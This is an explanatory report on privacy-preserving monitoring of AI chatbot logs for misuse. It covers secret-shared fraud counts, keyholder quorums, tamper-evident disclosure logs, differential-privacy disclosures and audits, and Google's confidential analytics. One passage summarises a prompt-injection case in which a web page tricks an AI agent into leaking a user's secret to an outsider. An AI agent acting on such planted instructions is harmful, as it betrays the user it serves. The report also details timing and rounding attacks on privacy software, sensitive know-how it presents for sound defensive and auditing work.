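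Two weaknesses need rules instead of cryptography. First, an investigator could submit a list that contains only Alice, and the result would reveal her flag. The keyholders should therefore set a minimum length for every list and check where it came from, since an investigator could pad a short list with invented accounts. Second, the provider already knows who is on the payment and network lists, so if Alice is on both but not among the matches, the provider learns that she has no fraud flag. The protocol hides people who appear on one list much better than people who appear on nearly all of them.

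### Opening one user's record

Often the provider already knows which account it wants to examine. For example, a bank might report that someone has been defrauding its customers from an email address that belongs to one of the provider's accounts. The computing parties could open that account's row for the week, but the row contains only "1, 0, 0". In the running example, 85% of fraud flags are wrong, so a flag on its own is poor evidence. Someone has to read the conversations, which is possible only if the provider has kept them.

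The server could store users' conversations in a form that no single person can open. At the end of each week, it would encrypt each user's conversations with a fresh key, split the key among three keyholders, and delete the original text and key. It would delete the encrypted text after 30 days. It would have to store every user's conversations this way, since storing only flagged ones would reveal who had a flag.

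The keyholders can use a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, which lets any two of the three rebuild the key. Suppose the key is 42 and numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. The server picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line $y=42+17x$. The keyholders receive its heights at $x$ = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two of these points determine the line, whose height at $x=0$ is the key. A keyholder with only one point can't narrow down the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one slope that fits the point.

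Requiring approval from two of three keyholders, rather than all three, means fewer justified requests are refused but more unjustified ones are approved. If each keyholder independently approves 90% of justified requests and 10% of unjustified ones, 73% of justified requests and 0.1% of unjustified ones pass when all three must agree. When two are enough, 97% of justified requests and 2.8% of unjustified ones pass. In practice the keyholders will not decide independently, because they all read the same request by the same investigator, so at least one of them should be able to ask for the evidence behind it. The provider should hold no more than one of the three pieces, and two outsiders who depend on its money are a weak check on it.

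The request should be in writing and rest on evidence from outside the store, such as the bank's report. Besides its legal benefit, this preserves the differential privacy guarantee for all other users, because opening an account reveals only that user's data when the decision to open it doesn't depend on anyone's flags. If the investigator opens accounts because they are flagged, the choice of accounts reveals the flags.

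Using a separate key for each user and week prevents an investigator with permission for the first week of May from reading April's chats. Within the permitted week, the keyholders should open both sides of the conversation. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint suggests that a user's words can be very misleading without the replies.

Automatic rules can also narrow the scope. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) proposes that cloud companies keep and inspect particular logs only when a high-precision test indicates a specific kind of misuse. The fraud classifier is far less precise than that, since it is assumed to wrongly flag one user in 1,000. To be right about 95% of the users it flags while still catching 1,800 fraudsters, it could wrongly flag only about 95 others, fewer than one user in 100,000.

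### Records that the provider can't hide

Anthropic and its auditors can use the company's log of reviewers' access, but the people whose chats it concerns must trust the company to act on it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that lets users check for themselves. It runs the AI model inside trusted hardware and keeps a user's data there by default. Before sending anything derived from that data to the provider or an outside website, the software must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read.

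With a simple log, the provider could write the entry in one log and show the user another. To prevent this, CORDE keeps the log in separate trusted hardware and identifies it by a unique cryptographic key. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks that the AI service is tied to that key, and it checks for the same key when it later retrieves the entries. If an entry is missing or altered, the user gets an error. In a test where an AI agent made frequent calls to outside services, recording added 0.44% to the time each task took.

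Shiina and colleagues also demonstrate an investigation in which no person reads the chat. In the example, a web page tricks an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outsider, and the user discovers this in the log. A second agent then examines the conversation inside the protected hardware and writes the provider a report that explains the cause without repeating the secret. The log records the report before it leaves the hardware.

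This works because the user wants the investigation. A fraudster who could read the log immediately would learn about an investigation as it began, and could move the money or open new accounts. A misuse system therefore has to seal each entry temporarily, as Segal and colleagues suggest for warrants, perhaps for 90 days. CORDE guarantees that a user who successfully retrieves the log sees every disclosure. With a 90-day seal, it could guarantee this only for disclosures more than 90 days old. Investigators will ask for longer seals in difficult cases, so the keyholders, not the investigators, should decide on extensions.

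Another limit of CORDE is that a provider could record something in a code that only it understands. Shiina and colleagues assume that no provider would risk this because the entry would remain as evidence. Users also have to check their logs, which most probably won't do, so notifying them directly is better. If a provider opened the records of all 118 flagged users in a small country, it would later have to write to about 100 innocent people and explain why its staff had read their chats. That prospect should make investigators more careful about what they ask for.

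The provider should also publish totals for how many requests the keyholders received and refused, how many accounts they opened, and how many of those involved misuse. The last number is the most informative, because outsiders can use it to see how often the provider reads innocent people's conversations. A small total can expose someone, just as a small misuse count can. If Brazil had one referral in a quarter, a reader of the local news might know who was referred. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would hide that person and barely change a worldwide total of 200.

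### Whether an opening route will widen

Critics of controlled access have long argued that access granted for a limited purpose will not stay limited. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) made the best-known version of this argument in *Keys Under Doormats*, about proposals to give governments access to encrypted messages. They argued that such access makes systems more complicated and so harder to secure, and that whoever holds the keys becomes a target for thieves. Keeping keys also means giving up one of the best protections in modern cryptography, destroying each key as soon as it has been used. If one government can demand access, others will too.

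All of these objections apply to keyholders who store pieces of every user's weekly key. They are weaker here than for encrypted messages, because a chatbot provider has already processed the conversation in plain text and usually keeps it. A quorum of keyholders would be a new danger in a messaging service that can't read anything, but it is an improvement on a chatbot company's ordinary logs.

The events of 2025 and 2026 give the critics some support. Anthropic extended its retention rule from two models to six in five months, adding each new generation of its strongest models. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals after one terrible case, and a court gave newspaper publishers access, as evidence, to logs that OpenAI kept for running its service. Each step had a defensible reason, which is how one would expect access to chat logs to expand. But large customers, including the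 biggest banks in the United States, persuaded Anthropic to build a system in which its own staff need not read the logs. Nothing comparable has happened for ordinary users, who have far less bargaining power.

In these examples, one company or one court could change the rules, so they provide little evidence about how well a quorum with outside members would resist such changes. Such a quorum would at least make some changes visible, because the provider would have to persuade the outside members or replace them. It would not stop a legislature from ordering all the keyholders to cooperate.

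The opposing argument is that a provider won't adopt a monitoring system that leaves it unable to act. It has a legal duty to report child abuse images, and after Tumbler Ridge it knows it will face public questions if it misses a killer. If it can't open anything in the protected store, it will keep a second, unprotected copy of its logs for investigators, and the cryptography will protect nobody. Both companies' new systems support this argument, because even the versions they sell to customers with the strictest privacy rules single out accounts and let somebody look into them.

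That is a good reason to have a way to open records, but not to build it into the store used for counting, since the weekly count never needs it. If the computing parties add up the flags and delete the shares, an investigator, a thief or a court has nothing to open, even if the policy later changes. Investigations can use a separate store of encrypted conversations, with a 30-day limit, outside keyholders and delayed notice, though the scope of that store might still widen over the years. Keeping the two apart means that the provider can't use investigations to justify holding everyone's flags for longer, and that users who distrust the investigation store still have some reason to accept the counting system.

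## Checking a system's claims before relying on it

A reviewer can't tell from a published count whether the system that produced it protects anyone's privacy, so the reviewer has to start with what the provider discloses about the system, then test whether the software works as described.

### What a provider has to publish

Near and Darais wrote their NIST guidelines to help people evaluate claims about differential privacy. Their 2023 draft presents a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of privacy just below it. The lower layers cover the correctness of the software, its security and who has access, and the base is the decision to collect the data at all. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so an ε of 0.1 doesn't protect users if staff can open the database. NIST says the final version makes the draft's wording more precise. Near and Darais call the draft a first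 step toward a standard, so a provider that cites it to call a product "NIST-certified" is overstating what it has shown.

The table applies the guidelines to the weekly fraud count, with the yearly budget of 1 from the earlier example.

| What to disclose | A sufficient answer | What a vague answer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | All of one account's fraud flags in any 52 consecutive weeks | Protection for single conversations only |
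| ε and δ per answer | ε = 1/52, about 0.019; δ = 0 | Too little noise |
| Total ε and δ, and the period | ε = 1 and δ = 0 for any 52 consecutive weeks, all analysts together | A budget that starts afresh every week |
| Permitted queries | One worldwide count a week | Questions about very small groups |
| Computing parties | Each party's name, owner and funding, and how many could rebuild a flag together | Two parties under one company's control |
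| Routes around the interface | Every other way to reach the same logs, and who may use it | Staff who can read the chats anyway |

A reviewer should insist on seeing δ, because a provider can get a smaller ε from the same noise by choosing a larger δ. In one of Near and Darais' examples, the same amount of noise gives ε = 1.45 with a δ of 0.01, or ε = 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. A provider could truthfully report the smaller ε, although a δ of 0.01 is far too high for 10 million users. Under the draft, providers should therefore also report the original noise parameters, so that others can recalculate ε with a δ of their choice.

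A provider is most likely to leave out the last row of the table. That row should cover reviewers' samples, the store for investigations, legal demands, account-level alerts like those OpenAI and Anthropic send to business customers, and other statistics from the same logs. If the company's safety report states that exactly 11,798 accounts had a fraud flag in the first week of May, the noise in that week's count no longer protects anyone.

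Near and Darais also warn that a system that answers new questions as analysts think of them is harder to secure than a fixed set of published figures, partly because analysts have time to look for bugs in it.

### Three mistakes that break the guarantee

Even complete disclosures describe only the intended design. The software can depart from it in ways that leave the published figures looking normal.

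One mistake is to get the sensitivity wrong. On the clock face that runs from 0 to 99, a total of 99 becomes 0 when one more user is flagged, so one person changes the answer by 99, and noise sized for a change of 1 is too small to hide that. Ordinary computer integers also wrap around, but at much larger numbers. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that essentially all the software libraries for differential privacy did not account for this. Decimals have a related problem, because one person's value can change how a large total is rounded. In one of their constructions, with $n$ people in the data, that changes the sum by $n-1$ times the amount the libraries allowed for.

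Someone can expose the flaw by running the software repeatedly on two datasets that differ in one person and guessing each time which dataset it used. If the claimed ε of 0.5 were correct, even the best guesser would be wrong at least 38% of the time, or about 7,550 times in 20,000, but in one experiment Casacuberta and colleagues were wrong only three times.

The demonstrated attacks used contrived data, and a real attack would usually require an analyst who can choose how the software turns each record into a number. Limiting analysts to a short list of permitted queries removes that choice. The maintainers of the affected libraries, including Google's and IBM's, all indicated they were working on fixes. These include refusing any settings under which a total could overflow, and converting decimals to whole numbers before adding them.

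Secret-shared totals wrap around at a fixed modulus, but Casacuberta and colleagues show that this does not weaken privacy if whole-number noise wraps around with them. The computing parties meet that condition when they add noise to their shares before combining them. If the modulus is too small, the published count will be wrong but still private.

Decimal noise can fail to protect privacy even when the sensitivity is right. A computer stores a decimal to about 16 significant digits, so the numbers it can represent lie closer together near zero than far from it. Mironov showed in 2012 that the usual way of drawing Laplace noise therefore never produces certain values. Suppose the published count is 11,798.3 followed by a dozen more digits, and an observer who knows every flag except Alice's has narrowed the true count to 11,797 or 11,798. The observer subtracts each from the published count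 and checks which result the software could have drawn as noise. If only one is possible, the observer learns Alice's flag, whatever ε the provider has stated.

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues showed in *Are We There Yet?* (2021) that Gaussian noise from several widely used programming tools had the same weakness. A long string of decimals in a published count is a reason to ask how the software draws its noise. Mironov's remedy was to round the noisy answer coarsely and limit its range, which loses some accuracy. Whole-number noise avoids the problem. According to Near and Darais, most libraries meant for practical use now deal with rounding.

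The third mistake is to let an answer's timing reveal private information. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan described such attacks in 2011. An analyst who can write queries adds an instruction to run a long calculation if Alice has a flag. The answer still has its noise, but it arrives a second late, and the delay reveals the flag. Near and Darais point out that an error message can also leak private information if the analyst makes the query divide by zero only when Alice's record is present.

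The usual remedy is to make every query take the same amount of time. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes a system that predicts how long a query will take and withholds the answer until that time has passed. If the query takes longer than predicted, the system increases its prediction for later queries.

Whole-number noise, which fixes the rounding problem, can also leak through timing. Some software generates it by simulating tosses of a biased coin until one lands heads, so larger noise takes longer. Jin and colleagues confirmed this in two published programs by averaging over more than a million draws. The headline success rate for their attack on a single answer, 99.65%, was at a weak privacy setting, and the rate fell to 69% at ε = 1. For a sum like theirs, an attacker could do about as well using the noisy answer without any timing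 information.

Even a small timing leak voids the formal guarantee, which assumes that an observer sees only the answer. Newer work, such as *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) and *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025), extends the definition to cover the answer and the running time together. In the design examined here, the parties always process the same number of coins. If the provider also publishes its count at a fixed time, such as noon every Monday, outside analysts can't infer the running time from when the count appears.

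Near and Darais advise using a well-tested library for differential privacy, when one exists, rather than writing one's own software. A secret-shared system can follow that advice only in part, because the parties draw the noise inside the joint computation, with code that few other people have used. Such a system needs more testing than an ordinary database with a standard library.

### Auditing with test accounts

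A privacy audit tries to break the guarantee for an account that the auditor controls. Suppose the provider claims ε = 1 for each user's activity in a week, but no one has noticed that its software applies the cap of one flag per week separately to the chat app, the coding tool and the programming interface. Someone who commits fraud in all three adds 3 to the count instead of 1.

The auditor uses a test copy of the system containing invented accounts, 11,797 of which have a fraud flag. The test account commits fraud hundreds of times in all three products. The auditor runs the weekly count 10,000 times with this account and 10,000 times without it, and records how often the answer is 11,800 or more. The table shows typical results with whole-number noise at ε = 1.

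| Data in the test copy | Answers of 11,800 or more |
|---|---|
| Without the test account | 364 (3.6%) |
| With it, if the software counts it once | 989 (9.9%) |
| With it, if the software counts it three times | 7,311 (73.1%) |

The limit on any test for a suspect also limits the auditor. Rearranged, it gives a lower bound on the real ε:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{detection rate}-\delta}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

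With the faulty software and δ = 0, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate is 73.1/3.6, or about 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 72.2% and the false-alarm rate at most 4.0%. The ratio is then at least 18 and the real ε at least 2.9, so the claim of ε = 1 is false.

Correct software would give a lower bound of about 0.84 by the same calculation. That is compatible with ε = 1, but an audit can't prove such a claim, only refute it, because a better test might find more leakage.

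The choice of test account matters more than the number of runs. Only 100 runs on each side would typically still be enough to show that the faulty software's real ε is at least 1.8. Even 10,000 runs would not have revealed the fault with an account that used only the chat app, because the software counts that account correctly. The auditor should therefore build accounts that test every limit in the design. The auditor also has to fix the threshold of 11,800 in advance or choose it using separate runs, because picking the threshold that makes the leak look largest after seeing the results would exaggerate the leak.

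If the provider lets the auditor switch off the noise in the test copy, two runs are enough to expose this fault, because the count rises from 11,797 to 11,800. This is a good first check, though it can't find faults in the noise itself.

Repeating the count on live data would weaken the privacy that the audit is meant to check, since each run releases another answer about real users. At ε = 1 per run, 20,000 runs would bring the total ε to 20,000. The audit therefore needs evidence that the test copy runs the same program as the live system. The computing parties or an attestation from trusted hardware can supply it.

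An auditor could do some live testing if the provider publishes counts by country. The provider could reserve 100 invented country codes, and each week the auditor would put a flagged test account in each of 50 codes chosen at random. No real users have these codes, so the test uses none of real users' privacy budget, and it yields 5,200 answers a year. It would catch mistakes better than deceit, because a dishonest provider could treat the invented codes differently.

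### Google's provably private insights

Google's system for studying how people use AI is a useful case because the company has published so much about it. It relies on trusted hardware where the design examined here uses MPC. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in the Recorder app for Pixel phones:

1. The phones of users who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone" select some transcripts to upload.
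2. Each phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in trusted hardware. It checks that a public log lists both the service's software and the access policy, which names the programs that may process the data.
3. The phone encrypts the transcripts and uploads them. The key service releases the decryption key only to the programs in the policy.
4. Inside AMD processors, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics. The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
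5. Another program counts the topics, adds noise and releases the totals.

The key service also records which uploads the system has already used. An operator who restarted the key service to wipe that record would also destroy the decryption keys, and so could not use those uploads again.

Set against the disclosure list, the published details are good but incomplete.

| What to disclose | What Google has published |
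|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | One user, according to the announcement; one upload, according to the technical paper |
| ε and δ | ε = 1 for the published chart of topics; the announcement gives no δ, though the access policy must contain one |
| Total over time | A limit on how often the system may use each upload |
| Permitted queries | Any question put to the language model, with only noisy totals released |
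| Who computes | Google, on AMD processors |

A reviewer should mainly query the two descriptions of the unit of privacy. Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload separately, so a user whose phone uploads ten times could have a guarantee of ε = 10. Both descriptions hold if each user uploads only once in the period covered. They say that teams that want to protect a user's whole week must plan the upload schedule carefully, and that they are working on software to group uploads by user. Until that software is ready, the reviewer needs to see the schedule.

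Outsiders can verify much of the rest. The code is public, and anyone can rebuild the programs from it and compare their fingerprints with those in the log. A policy may authorise several versions of a program, and the reviewer has to check them all, because any of them could process the data. Nobody outside Google can verify that it deletes uploads on time. A public log protects users only if somebody reads it, so a reviewer should also ask who has done these checks.

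The access policy doesn't contain the question that analysts put to the language model. The noise protects users' privacy whatever the question is. But a provider could make misuse counts unreliable by changing its definition of fraud from one week to the next, and outsiders would see only the trend. A provider that adopted this design should publish the wording of the question and the date of every change.

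Cheu and colleagues also describe a privacy leak they avoided. Their software calculates the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload and uses it to set the amount of noise. Suppose an operator surrounds Alice's upload with 82 fakes that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd percentile is then Alice's own number, and the amount of noise reveals it. The system therefore adds noise to the percentile too, and calculates it from a random portion of uploads that it leaves out of the final count. An auditor who added one test account to an ordinary population would not have found this leak.

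The hardware remains the weak point. In Tandon (2026), *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a slide on hardware confidentiality has the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware". The design does not require trust in Google's routing software, but that software passes the encrypted uploads between the protected programs, so it is well placed to exploit the side channels that Cheu and colleagues leave open. The noise in the final totals does not close them. Dividing the data between two manufacturers' chips, as CoVault does, would at least require an attacker to break both designs.

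How much a flaw in the chip matters depends on where the data would otherwise be. A Recorder transcript might never have left the phone, so a flaw could expose it to Google for the first time. A chatbot provider has already received the plain text, so whether it has deleted its ordinary copy matters more to its users. An attestation can't verify that deletion, because it covers only the programs inside the protected hardware.
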